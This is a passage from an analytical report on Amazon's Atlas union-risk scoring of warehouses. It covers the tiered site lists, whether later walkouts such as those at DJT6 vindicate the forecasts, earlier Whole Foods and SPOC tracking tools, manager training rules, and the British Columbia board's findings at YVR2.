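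The monthly trends suggest that Amazon recalculates the scores at least once a month, and possibly more often, since Connections answers arrive every day. Amazon could feed in new comments every month without changing the model's weights for years, or it could have changed the weights several times since 2024.

The missing forecast period makes the scores especially hard to check. In Fong's account, Amazon expects Tier 2 sites to reach Tier 1 "eventually". If workers at a Tier 2 warehouse started signing cards two years after the forecast, Amazon could count that as a success for a forecast covering several years, but a forecast covering only the next three months would have been a false alarm.

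## Which warehouses were ranked highest for risk, and how well the ranking predicted events

Amazon put 16 warehouses in Tier 1 in the lists it compiled in 2024. Novara Media counts 14 in the United States and Canada and two in the United Kingdom. Reporters have named at least eight: BHX4 near Coventry, EMA4 in Sutton Coldfield, YVR2 in Delta, LDJ5 on Staten Island, SWF1 in New York State, DDT6 in Michigan, and two air hubs, KSBD in California and KCVG in Kentucky.

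Fong calls KCVG, at Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky International Airport, Amazon's primary North American air hub. When it opened, Amazon (2021) expected it to process millions of packages a week. A stoppage there could delay deliveries across the country, but no published account suggests that Amazon adjusts a building's score for its importance.

It is unclear how many warehouses were in Tier 2. Press names five, and gives the fullest details of individual sites in either tier.

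| Site | Tier | Score | Organisers Amazon listed | Complaints Amazon recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWF1, Rock Tavern, New York | 1 | Not reported | SWF1United and the Teamsters | Pay, time off in bad weather, equipment shortages |
| DDT6, Pontiac, Michigan | 1 | Not reported | The Teamsters | Safety, leadership |
| KSBD, San Bernardino, California | 1 | Not reported | "Internal Activists" | Pay, management, safety culture |
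| DJT6, Riverside, California | 2 | 223 | None reported | Stow and pick rates |
| DIL3, Chicago, Illinois | 2 | Not reported | None reported | Favouritism by managers |
| BHM1, Bessemer, Alabama | 2 | Not reported | None reported | Weekly shifts, attendance |
| SOR3, Portland, Oregon | 2 | Not reported | None reported | Women's restrooms |
| SNJ1, Woodland Park, New Jersey | 2 | Not reported | None reported | Music playlists, noise |

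"Stow and pick rates" measure how fast workers put items away and collect them. The four missing Tier 2 scores should be between DJT6's 223 and the tier's upper limit of 300.

The Tier 2 complaints are mostly narrower than the Tier 1 complaints. The table lists pay as a complaint at two of the three Tier 1 sites and at none of the five Tier 2 sites. This may be because organisers look for demands that most of a workforce shares, so a campaign changes what people complain about. But eight sites are too few to establish a pattern, and Press may have picked out only the most striking complaint at each Tier 2 site.

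### The two British warehouses

BHX4 has the better-documented history. In January 2023 its workers became the first in Britain to strike against Amazon, and in July 2024 the GMB lost a recognition ballot there by 28 votes. Breese gives both dates but also writes that the ballot took place "six months later" than the strike. The dates are 18 months apart, so "six months" is probably the mistake.

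The union would have had a majority if 15 of its opponents had switched sides. Novara Media reports an "active organising campaign" at the site. Nobody has reported which month Amazon compiled the list, so it could date from before or after the ballot. Either way, Amazon could tell without a forecasting model that the GMB was organising at BHX4, because workers had gone on strike the year before and the campaign was either heading for an official vote or had just narrowly lost one.

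The reason EMA4 is in Tier 1 is less clear. The building is a £500 million robotic fulfilment centre. Novara Media reports that Amazon's file records an earlier strike there, but gives no date for it and mentions no current campaign. BHM1 shows that a past dispute alone does not keep a building in Tier 1, so Amazon may have known of more recent organising at EMA4 or given it a very low score.

### Campaigns that Amazon already knew about

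Many of the named Tier 1 sites had open campaigns or recent strikes before 2024. Besides the strike at BHX4, workers at DDT6 walked out in July 2023, and Unifor's drive at YVR2 became public that autumn.

SWF1 is another clear case. Workers and their supporters picketed outside the warehouse with Teamsters trucks on 27 November 2023, according to a local news report by Castañeda. They wanted better wages, safety protocols and treatment. The Teamsters' announcement of the rally (2023) named SWF1United, the same group that Amazon later listed. Nine days after the rally, the NLRB received a charge against Amazon at the site. The case page, *Amazon SWF1 Fulfillment Center* (NLRB, 2023), lists an allegation about Weingarten rights, which let a worker have a representative present at an interview that could lead to discipline. The case is still open.

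The complaints Amazon recorded at SWF1 only partly match those workers were making in public. Both include pay, and Amazon also recorded a shortage of harnesses, which is a safety problem. But one worker quoted in the Teamsters' announcement objected to unclear and unreasonable work rates, and the union cited an injury rate of 6.3 per 100 full-time workers. Press's description of Amazon's entry doesn't include work rates or injuries.

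Fong calls the list Amazon's own record of facilities with "active union threats", which fairly describes Tier 1. Because union threats at these sites were already active, later strikes there are weak evidence that Amazon can forecast union activity. For example, Amazon could have identified SWF1 from local newspaper coverage alone.

KSBD is a slightly better test, because two of the reported events there happened while Amazon was gathering its data or afterwards. More than 100 workers walked out in July 2024 over what the Teamsters called retaliation for organising. That December, workers at the San Bernardino air hub joined a wider strike against Amazon, according to a union statement reported by Fortune (2024). If the list dates from the first half of 2024, Amazon had placed the hub in its highest risk class before both events. But it had also recorded "Internal Activists" there, so it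 already knew that some workers were organising and, at most, correctly expected the trouble to continue.

### The walkouts at DJT6

Tier 2 is a better test of the ranking because it covers warehouses where Amazon expected a campaign but had not necessarily seen one. The most impressive case is DJT6, which had the lowest score in the tier and where Press counts three walkouts since Amazon gathered the data.

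Press also wrote the fullest account of them, *Amazon Workers Keep Walking Out* (In These Times, 2026). The campaign, with Teamsters Local 1932, became public in December 2025, when the overnight shift walked out at about 1 a.m. during the holiday rush and picketed for around five hours. Workers walked out again in March 2026 after Amazon fired Andres Aguayo, who was involved in the organising. Amazon told In These Times that it had fired him for violating company data policies.

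The third walkout was a one-day strike on 2 September 2026. When it announced the strike, Teamsters (2026) called DJT6 Amazon's largest warehouse in the country. The article gives the number of walkouts as four in one place and three elsewhere, but it describes only three.

Amazon disputes the scale of the protests, and said that fewer than 1 per cent of employees took part in the December walkout. *Teamsters Target Amazon Site for Protest, Company Denies Any Disruption* (2026), a local news report, gives both sides' accounts of the September strike. Amazon spokeswoman Eileen Hards said there was no evidence that any employee had joined the protest, and that anyone who did would have done so on a break. The union claimed to have brought the site to "a 24-hour stop". Emmanuel Cadena, a DJT6 worker who supports the union, estimated that 50 to 80 people on the day shift walked out.

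Cadena's estimate is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that there was no sign of any employee taking part, though a walkout of that size might still have had little effect on deliveries. Whether Amazon's forecast for DJT6 came true depends partly on what Atlas predicts. If it predicts organising, the forecast was right, especially as the Teamsters say that a majority of the warehouse's workers have now signed union cards, which would meet the definition of Tier 1. If it predicts serious interruptions to work, the forecast would be a false alarm so far, based on Amazon's account of September.

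The first walkout came between one and two years after Amazon compiled the data, so it counts as a correct prediction only if the company intended its forecast to extend that far ahead.

Some of the people involved were not at DJT6 when Amazon produced the score. In September 2026, Cadena had worked there for just over a year, so Cadena's survey answers and complaints could not have contributed to a score from 2024. Kain Kazsuk, a night-shift worker who took part in all three walkouts, had been there for nearly two years and could have arrived only near the end of the period. Two workers do not represent a whole warehouse, but turnover makes it unlikely that the model had detected a group of unhappy people who later walked out. If the low score reflected something real, it was more likely a lasting feature of the building, its managers or the area.

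The complaint that Amazon recorded in 2024, about the pace of stowing and picking, did not closely match the issues in the later dispute. By 2026 workers were pressing managers about conveyor noise, the firing of a colleague and the lack of security guards after a former employee got into the building with a gun. Pace may have been part of the general demand for safer conditions, but In These Times does not mention it among the causes of the walkouts.

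To be worth its cost, Atlas has to predict better than a crude rule such as "watch large warehouses near an existing campaign". That rule might have picked out DJT6 without survey answers, Reddit posts or hundreds of other data points. DJT6 and KSBD are both in the Inland Empire, a warehouse belt east of Los Angeles where Amazon employed more than 40,000 people by 2021, and the Teamsters were already active at KSBD in 2024.

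### The other Tier 2 sites

BHM1, like most of Tier 1, is a poor test of the ranking because the risk there was already obvious. After two union elections, any experienced manager would have thought workers in Bessemer might organise again.

DIL3, SOR3 and SNJ1 could be more informative, because Press mentions no earlier campaigns there. But DJT6 is the only Tier 2 site where Press describes later events, and the histories of the other four since 2024 remain unchecked. The same is true of DDT6 in Tier 1. The lack of reported events doesn't mean the ranking was wrong about these sites, because a petition or short walkout at one warehouse may get only a paragraph in a local paper or a union newsletter. DJT6 may also not be typical of Tier 2.

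### Why a few hits prove little

The success rate implied by the one known hit, DJT6, depends on how many warehouses were in Tier 2. If the tier contained ten, the rate would be at least 10 per cent, but if it contained 60, the minimum would be less than 2 per cent. The number of events at warehouses in Tiers 3, 4 and 5 matters just as much, because a model that misses most campaigns is of little use even if some of its warnings are right.

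A forecast can easily look better than it is. Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouses, and workers at 20 of them organise or walk out during the year. Its model flags 15 of those 20 in advance, but it also flags 49 of the other 980, where nothing happens. Only 15 of its 64 flags, or 23 per cent, are right.

Now suppose managers already knew about campaigns at 12 of the 15 correctly flagged warehouses and knew of no others. The fair test of the model is how well it does on the remaining 988 warehouses.

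| Invented example | All warehouses | Without the 12 known campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 1,000 | 988 |
| Warehouses with an event | 20 (2%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Warehouses flagged | 64 | 52 |
| Correct flags | 15 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 23% | 6% |
| Share of events flagged in advance | 75% | 38% |

Most of the model's apparent success came from campaigns that could have been found without it. When those campaigns are excluded, 49 of the 52 flags are false alarms, and the model misses five of the eight events that would have surprised the company.

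The model still has some predictive value. A flagged warehouse without a known campaign has a 6 per cent chance of an event, about seven times the average for such warehouses. This could be good enough for deciding where to look first, if looking takes few resources and does no harm, but it would be a bad reason to treat all 52 workforces as if they were about to strike.

When events are rare, overall accuracy is almost no guide to whether a forecast is useful. A company could also describe the same model as 95 per cent accurate, because it is right about 946 of the 1,000 warehouses, including 931 quiet ones that it correctly leaves unflagged. A model that never flagged any warehouse would be right about 980 of them, or 98 per cent.

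Atlas could be much better or worse than this example. The published accounts contain no success rate and no mention of Amazon ever testing the model.

### What data would measure its accuracy

Amazon could measure how well the ranking predicted events with records it probably already has. It would need the score of every warehouse on a fixed date, including those ranked lowest for risk, and a list of what happened at each one over a set period afterwards. It would have to decide beforehand which events count, so that nobody could add a petition to the list of successes or leave out a small walkout after seeing the scores.

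The date when managers first learned of each campaign is just as important, because without it no one can tell which warnings gave Amazon new information. Amazon's log of organising events should contain approximate dates.

With these records, an analyst could calculate how often events followed at warehouses in each score range. To use invented figures, if events followed within a year at 20 per cent of warehouses scoring between 200 and 300, 5 per cent of those between 300 and 500 and 1 per cent of those above 500, that would be good evidence that the score sorts warehouses by risk. The analyst could then test a simple rule the same way, such as flagging any warehouse near a known campaign, to see how much Atlas improves on it.

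Outsiders can partly check the ranking against events in the United States. The file contains the lists, and the NLRB publishes its cases by employer and location, as its page on SWF1 shows. Somebody could search for each listed warehouse and count the union election petitions filed after 2024. Charges of unlawful conduct are a less reliable measure, because one worker's dispute can produce a charge at a warehouse where nobody is organising. Many walkouts never lead to an NLRB case.

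The December 2024 strike provides another check on the ranking. Fortune reports that the Teamsters had asked workers at seven delivery warehouses in California, Georgia, Illinois and New York to strike. If Amazon had placed most of the seven in Tier 4 or 5, that would be strong evidence that the model predicts poorly. The comparison would need care because the union's wider campaign covered contract drivers as well as Amazon's own employees, and Atlas may not be designed to forecast what drivers do.

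### How Amazon's response can change the result

Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because Amazon intervenes at its high-risk warehouses, and its specialists concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2. If a low score leads Amazon to replace an unpopular manager or campaign against the union, and the workers then decide not to organise, the warning will look like a false alarm although it may have been correct.

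Suppose that, in the invented example, ten of the 52 flagged warehouses without known campaigns would have had an event if the company had done nothing, and that its response prevented seven of those events. An analyst would see three events and conclude that 6 per cent of the flags were right, when the true figure was 19 per cent.

Amazon describes Atlas as a tool for finding where workers need support. If the company then gives that support, some of the trouble it forecasts should never happen, which would make the ranking look less accurate than it was. The GMB and Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns on technology and justice, accuse Amazon of using "dirty tricks", including mass hiring, to swing the ballot at BHX4. Such tactics would have the same effect on the ranking's apparent accuracy. Nobody has shown that Atlas prompted any particular decision at BHX4.

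Managers' response to a risk score can also cause the event it was meant to prevent. The March walkout at DJT6 followed the firing of an organiser, and the July 2024 walkout at KSBD was over alleged retaliation. In such cases the model could appear right because of what managers did after reading the score. Closer attention would also inflate the success rate, since managers warned about a warehouse are more likely to notice a few people signing cards.

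Concessions do not always end a campaign. Workers at DJT6 walked out in September even after they got the security guards they had asked for and, according to Kazsuk, Amazon reworked parts of the noisy conveyor system. It is therefore risky to assume that Amazon's intervention explains why a Tier 2 warehouse has had no unrest.

One way to separate the forecast's accuracy from the effect of Amazon's response is to compare warehouses on either side of 300, the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. Warehouses scoring 295 and 305 should be very similar, but those at 295 would get more attention if Amazon's specialists concentrate on warehouses below the boundary. If that attention prevents organising, warehouses just below 300 should have fewer events than those just above it. An analyst could then test the forecast on the warehouses above 300, where Amazon would intervene less, by checking whether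 events become rarer as scores rise. The comparison would be informative only if enough warehouses score close to 300, which only Amazon knows.

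## How Atlas compares with Amazon's earlier union-risk tools

Amazon was looking for ways to track union risk at least four years before it compiled the 2024 lists. In 2020, leaked documents showed that Whole Foods Market, the grocery chain Amazon bought in 2017, was scoring its stores for union risk, and that Amazon's own staff had proposed software for mapping unions alongside crime and bad weather.

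### The Whole Foods store map

Business Insider reported on the Whole Foods map on 20 April 2020, after seeing documents about it and speaking to at least five people who knew of it. The other published accounts mostly relay that report. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, Whole Foods gave each of its 510 stores a risk score calculated from more than two dozen metrics and showed the scores on an interactive map.

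Whole Foods sorted the metrics into three groups. One group, "external risks," covered conditions around a store. The Verge's *Whole Foods is Reportedly Using a Heat Map to Track Stores* (2020) includes the size of local union membership, and El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, adds the distance to the nearest union and charges filed with the NLRB. The map also included the local unemployment rate and the share of families living in poverty, presumably in the same group.

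"Team member sentiment" came from internal surveys on workplace quality and safety, and on whether employees, whom Whole Foods calls "team members", felt supported and respected.

The third group, "store risks", probably included most of the other metrics that reporters mention, such as turnover, racial diversity, employee "loyalty" and calls to a human resources tip line. Levitan (2020), a Harvard law student writing for the labour blog OnLabor, also lists violations recorded by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

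Each group seems to have had its own score. The Verge refers to "external risk scores", and El Cronista quotes a passage that says sentiment is probably the first score the reader's efforts will improve. Whole Foods presumably wrote this for managers, who can influence whether staff feel supported but not how far a store is from a union office. None of these accounts explains how the company combined the three groups, or whether a high number meant high or low risk.

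El Cronista reports that, according to the documents, the stores at higher risk had:

- less diversity
- lower pay
- higher total sales
- more workers' compensation claims, which employees make after injuries at work

Levitan likewise notes that the model treated greater racial diversity as a sign of lower risk.

These could be findings about where workers organise, or they could just describe the formula. If Whole Foods counted low diversity as a risk, its highest-risk stores would tend to have low diversity whether or not diverse workforces are harder to organise. To establish a link, the company would have had to compare stores where workers had tried to unionise with stores where they had not. None of the accounts mentions such a comparison. Total sales are also hard to interpret, because stores that sell more probably employ more people, and the number of employees may be what matters.

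A statement on the Whole Foods map in the documents described it as "designed to identify stores at risk of unionisation", so that the company could send resources to "the highest need locations" before problems grew. Computer Weekly could not establish what those resources were. Whole Foods claimed in reply to Business Insider that an "overwhelming majority" of its employees preferred a "direct relationship" with the company to union representation.

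In May 2020, five U.S. senators wrote to John Mackey, then chief executive of Whole Foods, to object to the map. They were particularly concerned about the tip-line calls, which employees are supposed to be able to make anonymously. Amazon answered on 1 June that it "does not conduct internal tracking to identify or monitor individual Team Members" who may be organising, according to a second Senate letter that October. The quoted denial covers only individuals, so it does not contradict the reports that Whole Foods scored its stores. Amazon drew the same distinction in 2026, when it told Breese that Atlas works only at the site and building level.

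### The geoSPatial Operating Console

The second tool, the geoSPatial Operating Console (SPOC), had a much wider scope. In October 2020 Recode, an American technology news site, described an 11-page internal Amazon memo, dated that February, with a request for staff and funds for the system. The request was part of plans to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on analysing and mapping threats to the company. SPOC would combine data from three groups: Employee Relations (ER), the Global Intelligence Unit and the Global Intelligence Program.

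The memo listed about 40 data sets. Around half concerned unions or employee issues such as mandatory overtime and safety incidents, while others covered threats such as crime and weather. Recode quotes the names of three that concerned unions:

- "Whole Foods Market Activism/Unionization Efforts"
- "union grant money flow patterns"
- "Presence of Local Union Chapters and Alt Labor Groups" (alt-labour groups campaign for workers without being traditional unions)

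The last two suggest that Amazon was interested in how strong unions were near its buildings. A former senior human resources manager at Amazon, who read the memo for Recode, thought the company could use the tool to consider the finances of the closest unions and how often local unions had won contracts. With such a tool, a warehouse might attract attention because a well-funded union had opened an office nearby, even if none of the warehouse's workers had complained. One proposed use was called "The Union Relationship Map", but the memo gave no further details.

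Recode does not mention a score. A map could show union offices, warehouses with mandatory overtime and an approaching storm together, and an analyst would have to decide which mattered.

Amazon spokesperson Jaci Anderson told Recode that SPOC monitored all types of external activity affecting employees' safety and well-being, including weather and power outages, and was not meant to single out unions. The former manager partly agreed, saying Amazon could use SPOC to redirect orders during a severe storm so that warehouse workers could stay at home, but also considered it "definitely part-strategy of union avoidance". About half of the data sets concerned unions or employee issues, so labour was clearly a major part of the plan.

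It is unclear whether Amazon ever finished SPOC. The company did not comment on whether the memo was genuine, according to Amnesty International, but Anderson's explanation of what SPOC monitored implies that some form of it existed.

Amazon employees found the memo while investigating an unfamiliar email address. The address was linked to the ER team and subscribed to dozens of internal mailing lists about worker issues and diversity groups. The employees traced it to the SPOC project and feared that human resources was quietly monitoring their conversations. Recode names no mailing lists among SPOC's data sets, so the email address is the only published evidence that SPOC included employees' messages.

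### Facebook groups and intelligence analysts

Two other 2020 reports concern monitoring by Amazon's staff rather than a scoring tool. In September, Vice News reported that Amazon had been secretly monitoring workers' private Facebook groups, partly to track plans for strikes and protests. In October, Amnesty International's *It Is Time for Amazon to Respect Workers’ Right to Unionize* (2020) noted that Amazon had not publicly disavowed the claims. Amnesty had asked the company about them and was still waiting for a reply to its latest letter.

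The other report was about recruitment. *After public outcry, Amazon deletes listings for 2 intelligence jobs* (Hackett, 2020) reports that on 1 September Amazon removed advertisements for two intelligence analysts whose duties included tracking "labor organizing threats against the company". The jobs were in the Global Intelligence Program, which also dealt with insider threats and industrial espionage, according to Vice. One of the advertisements mentioned organised labour three times.

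Amazon said the job post "was not an accurate description of the role" and that it had been "made in error". In the October letter, four U.S. senators asked what was inaccurate about the post. The letter also quotes advertisements saying the analysts would brief senior ER staff on organising threats and write search strings "to monitor for future risk", duties that are hard to explain as a slip in wording.

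The advertisements are consistent with the SPOC memo, since the Global Intelligence Program was one of the three groups whose data SPOC would combine. The memo, written about six months before the advertisements, also included a request for staff. But none of the reports shows that Amazon wanted these analysts to work on SPOC.

### The three tools side by side

| | Whole Foods map | SPOC | Atlas |
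|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | Each of 510 stores | No scoring reported | Each warehouse |
| Inputs | More than two dozen metrics, including surveys, turnover, diversity and distance to a union | About 40 data sets, around half on unions or employee issues | "Hundreds of data points", including worker comments, workplace records and recorded organising |
| Output | Risk scores on a heat map | Maps and other visual displays | A score from 100 to 900, with tiers and monthly trends |
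| Stated purpose | To find stores at risk of unionisation early | To analyse and map data on unions and other "threats" | To clarify how Amazon evaluates workforce issues, union targets and labour threats |
| Source of the evidence | Documents and interviews, first reported by Business Insider | A memo seen by Recode | A training file disclosed in a labour case, with a copy online |

The evidence for Atlas is the easiest to check, but much less is known about how any input affects an Atlas score than about which variables raised a store's risk on the Whole Foods map.

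### What appears to be new in Atlas

The biggest apparent change is in the number of inputs, from about two dozen metrics at Whole Foods to hundreds of data points in Atlas, but the real increase may be smaller because Amazon is probably counting individual measurements. If Whole Foods had recorded 24 metrics every month for a year, it would have had 288 data points for each store without adding any new kind of information. A single SPOC data set could also contain thousands of entries.

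Amazon's handling of workers' comments is a clearer difference. Whole Foods already surveyed staff, but none of the accounts describes daily questions or software that analysed the answers. With daily answers and automated keyword searches, Amazon could notice a change in mood within weeks, whereas poverty rates and distances to union offices change slowly. The Whole Foods map may also have included data that changes quickly, since tip-line calls can rise suddenly, but nobody has reported how often the company updated it.

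Before the Atlas file, Amazon was reportedly considering software that would automatically block messages containing words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise" in a planned chat app for its workers. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji cite this 2022 report from The Intercept in a July 2026 paper for two American advocacy groups. Atlas uses keywords to measure discussion rather than suppress it.

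Atlas seems to be an advance on Amazon's earlier known tools, but other large employers were also using software to analyse what workers wrote by the time Amazon compiled the Atlas lists. Frerick and colleagues list Walmart, Starbucks and Delta Air Lines among companies that used an AI tool in 2024 to gauge employee sentiment from workplace communications.

SPOC had no forecast score, but the Whole Foods map already rated how likely employees at each store were to form or join a union. Atlas also forecasts sit-ins and other disruption, and adds a record of organising with severity ratings. Published accounts describe the Whole Foods scores in much less detail than those in Atlas, so the Whole Foods map may also have had tiers and trends.

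### What has stayed the same

The Whole Foods map and Atlas both include data on turnover, workplace safety, employees' opinions and local economic conditions. SPOC also included safety incidents. For all three tools, the company combined information about its workers with information about the surrounding area.

Their stated purposes are similar too. Whole Foods wanted to direct resources to high-risk stores with "the goal of mitigating risk". According to Amazon's file, quoted by Breese, the Atlas scale can inform "resource planning" and help "mitigate risks to Amazon labour structure". Both companies also describe the work in terms of need, with Whole Foods referring to its "highest need locations" and Amazon saying that Atlas helps it see where workers need more support.

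Atlas and SPOC also both involve Amazon's employee relations (ER) department. ER led the three groups that would supply data to SPOC, and its senior staff would have received the analysts' briefings. Managers' reports of organising enter Atlas as "employee relations events", and the file includes two training decks about ER. This is the strongest evidence of continuity, because it concerns a particular part of Amazon and not just a general interest in avoiding unions. ER could still have replaced one tool with an entirely new one.

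### Whether Atlas grew out of the earlier tools

No published source shows that Amazon built Atlas from the Whole Foods map or SPOC, or that any of the three shared software. The only documented overlap between the two earlier tools is SPOC's planned data set on union activity at Whole Foods. The Whole Foods map might have supplied that data, but Recode does not report that it did.

The similarities could have arisen without a common origin, since any employer trying to predict union activity would probably consider turnover, injuries and pay. Levitan describes extensive tracking of unionisation as common practice in American companies. Frerick and colleagues cite surveys in which union organisers reported that employers used electronic surveillance in 14 per cent of union elections in 1999 and 32 per cent in 2021.

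Atlas therefore may not use the same variables as the earlier tools. Racial diversity, the most sensitive of those variables, was part of the Whole Foods score but is not in Rosenblum's list of Atlas inputs. Union grants and distance to a union office are also missing from that list. Any of these could be among Atlas's unreported inputs, but there is no evidence that they are.

Inputs that sound alike may measure different things. Whole Foods used the distance to a union, while Atlas uses the distance to another workplace with union activity. A union office can be near a warehouse for decades without any organizing there, while a campaign at a nearby workplace may have started only a few weeks ago.

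## What managers are told to do with the scores

Amazon tells managers what the tiers are for, but the published accounts of its training file contain few instructions for responding to a particular score. According to Breese, the scale can "inform staffing decisions, resource planning, standard actions, and ownership". The aim is to reduce risks to Amazon's "labour structure". No published account defines that phrase, but it probably refers to the direct relationship Amazon prefers to have with its workers, without a union.

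| Stated use | What it could mean in a warehouse | What reporters found in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing decisions | Bringing in experienced managers, moving an unpopular supervisor or changing how many people the site hires | No example tied to a tier |
| Resource planning | Reserving money, training and specialists' time for riskier sites | Specialists concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2 |
| Standard actions | A set list of steps for each tier, such as extra meetings with workers | General training on talking and listening to workers, but no list by tier |
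| Ownership | Deciding who is responsible, perhaps the site's own manager in Tier 5 and a senior Employee Relations (ER) specialist in Tier 1 | No detail reported |

"Staffing decisions" is the vaguest of the four. It could mean replacing a supervisor whom workers accuse of favouritism or hiring people to dilute support for a union, so the phrase is not evidence of either. The British Columbia Labour Relations Board found that Amazon did hire people to dilute union support at YVR2.

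The phrase "standard actions" implies that Amazon has a checklist. If so, the checklist would show what changes when a warehouse drops from Tier 3 to Tier 2, which would settle most of the questions about how the company uses Atlas.

### The rules for talking about unions

Most of the training covers how managers should behave around workers, and it seems to apply whatever tier their building is in. Under the TIPS rules, managers must not threaten, interrogate, promise or spy. For example, they must not warn that the warehouse will close if the union wins, ask people whether they have signed a card, offer a raise to those who stay out of the union, or park outside a meeting to see who attends.

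Under the FORE rules, managers may share facts, opinions, rules and experiences, and Sagan found several suggested facts in the file. One is that every worker, including those who never supported the union, will have to pay dues if it wins. Another is that a union can use the details on a membership card to "contact you while you are home or off work", and that the people who turn up may not work at Amazon.

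Justin Gniposky, Unifor's organising director, called this fear-mongering and said such visits were not part of the union's campaign. A statement about what unions can do may be accurate but still mislead workers about what this union was doing.

Managers may also describe their own experiences with unions. Press quotes a warning in the slides: "Do not make up stories if you don't have one!!" How freely managers may give opinions depends on the province.

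Managers may not spy or ask who supports the union, but Amazon wants them to spend time with "informal leaders" who might volunteer the information. Sagan reports that these employees can also be "leveraged to share facts about the union" with co-workers. Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser did not answer Sagan's questions about these passages, but said employees have a legal right to discuss the union and share facts with each other.

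### Listening without "over-sympathising"

Much of the training is about being kind to workers. Press reports that managers are told to learn workers' names, ask about their holidays and remember details such as a daughter's soccer game. They are also told to give workers chances to vent and to "stand in the employee's shoes".

Novara Media found that the file also has pointers on listening to concerns without "over-sympathising". The published accounts do not explain what Amazon means by the word. The advice may be a legal precaution, since a manager who agrees that pay is too low could appear to be promising a raise. It may also be tactical, because workers could repeat the manager's words as an argument for a union.

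According to Press, ER staff also have to find out whether workers are willing to listen to "Amazon's philosophy and the facts about unions". They could therefore use a conversation about a broken scanner to present the company's case against a union.

### Compliance or union avoidance

Amazon presents all this as lawful and ordinary. Glasser told Sagan that the company "has followed the law" and believes "working directly together is the best answer for our employees". Amazon also describes Atlas as a way to find where workers need support. Parts of the file fit that account. The slides include repeated warnings to managers that provincial law protects the right to organise, and some of the complaints in the site lists, such as shortages of harnesses and batteries, are problems a manager could fix.

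Union officials see the system as a way to head off unions. Gniposky said Amazon was training people to "manipulate, harass workers into making a specific choice". Rachel Fagan, an organiser for the GMB, told Breese that the company uses the technology "to essentially outwit or manoeuvre workers". Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) list a similar tactic among the ways employers use digital technology against organising: building large data sets "to predict unionization and then target counter-organizing".

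The two readings overlap more than either side suggests. A manager who repairs the fans makes the building more bearable and also removes a reason to sign a union card. Employers in much of Canada can lawfully oppose a union within limits. TIPS and FORE teach managers those limits, so the training can be both a compliance programme and a way of avoiding unions.

But addressing grievances cannot be the only purpose. A company interested only in fixing problems would not need to know whether workers were open to its views on unions, or have reason to treat card signing as a severe event. Novara Media reports that Amazon denied using Atlas to counter union activity. The denial is hard to reconcile with a file that lists "labour union targets" among the things the framework evaluates, unless Amazon means only that Atlas does not itself trigger a campaign against a union.

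The documents leave unclear what Amazon does after a warehouse gets a low score. Press cites Fong's observation that they do not show how Amazon deploys ER staff in response to the risks it identifies.

### What the Board found at YVR2

Press uses the Labour Relations Board's July 2025 decision on YVR2, a Tier 1 site, to fill part of the gap. The decision (2025 BCLRB 131) describes in detail how Amazon responded to one union drive but does not mention a score.

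In February 2024, a few months after Unifor's drive became public, Amazon sent in its Rapid Response Team, and managers from elsewhere in Canada and the United States "pulsed" workers in one-to-one conversations. Managers also phoned employees on leave, describing the calls as "wellness checks". According to Press, the Board found that the union campaign was a factor in sending the team and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the drive. Amazon said the team was there to identify and address workplace concerns.

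The Board's vice-chair, Gurleen Sahota, concluded that the visiting managers "were attempting to determine the levels of union support" (Phan Nay, 2025, *Amazon Workers Win a Union as Company’s Tactics Slammed*), which is close to what the TIPS rules forbid. Nobody has reported whether the managers had seen these slides, so the finding doesn't show that they ignored their training.

Amazon also displayed messages on posters and screens, such as "Unions charge dues" and "Collective bargaining takes time". In another message, it told employees that wages after bargaining could be the same, higher or lower. The company told the Board it was only giving employees facts.

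According to Phan Nay, Sahota accepted that such conduct might have been defensible under the labour code, but judged it as part of a wider campaign in a vulnerable workplace. The decision, as quoted in Doorey's *How Three Simple Labor Laws Helped Unions Organize Amazon, UBER* (2025), found "implied threats that employees may lose benefits they currently have". The FORE rules have a weakness as a guide to the law, because a manager can check whether one statement is true, but the Board considered how many messages workers received, what they implied together and what else the company was doing.

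### The extra hiring

The Board also examined a surge in hiring at YVR2, where 148 people started work between March and June 2024. It found that Amazon had hired 58 more employees than it had planned.

Extra workers make certification harder because a union needs cards from a percentage of the workforce. When Unifor first applied, it thought the warehouse had about 575 employees, whereas Amazon said it had 640. At 640, the union would need 352 cards to reach the 55 per cent required for certification without a vote. If the company then added 58 people, it would need 384. Unifor would have to find 32 more supporters, many of them probably among new starters who had barely met an organiser. (These figures only illustrate the effect, since the size of the workforce kept changing.)

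Managers' messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, were important evidence. According to press reports, a regional finance manager asked the head of YVR2 on 22 May, the day after Unifor's second application, whether the site needed more goods routed through it. "I need volumes," the site head replied. They discussed sending an additional 400,000 units, which they acknowledged would get them fifty new hires. This looks bad for Amazon because the managers were looking for work to justify hiring, when companies normally hire to handle extra work.

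Amazon argued that it had planned the hiring before Unifor applied and that there was enough work. Sahota did not accept this. An employee had testified that the busy season runs from August to December, and the hiring did not follow the pattern of previous years. Sahota found that the hiring's timing and extent were "designed to defeat the union's organizing drive".

Amazon asked the Board to reconsider and lost. According to Global News, the panel saw "a deliberate decision by the employer" to add staff and dilute the union's support. The panel also rejected the argument that the right to free speech protected Amazon's campaign, according to heise online's *Canadian Labor Department strongly criticizes Amazon.com*.

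### No finding links these acts to Atlas

No reported finding ties the response team, the calls or the hiring to an Atlas score. The Board decided the case about ten months before it ruled on the training documents. Nobody has reported whether YVR2 was already in Tier 1 when the team arrived. Amazon had little need for a forecast to send people there, because the union drive had been public for months.

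In a Slack exchange that hints at Amazon's usual practice, a manager remarked on excessive hiring at "the site that is going thru vote" and added that "generally we do not hire at such sites", according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Accused of Hiring Spree to Block Canadian Union Drive*. Another replied that the instruction came from two levels above Chuck Cummings, an Amazon executive.

If the first manager was right, Amazon had a usual approach to staffing at warehouses facing a union vote, which sounds like one of the file's "standard actions". But YVR2 would then have been an exception, apparently on orders from senior executives, so it is less likely that the building's tier automatically led to the hiring. A message citing the tier as a reason for sending the team or adding staff would be much better evidence of a link, but no such message has surfaced.

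### Easing discipline during the Bessemer vote

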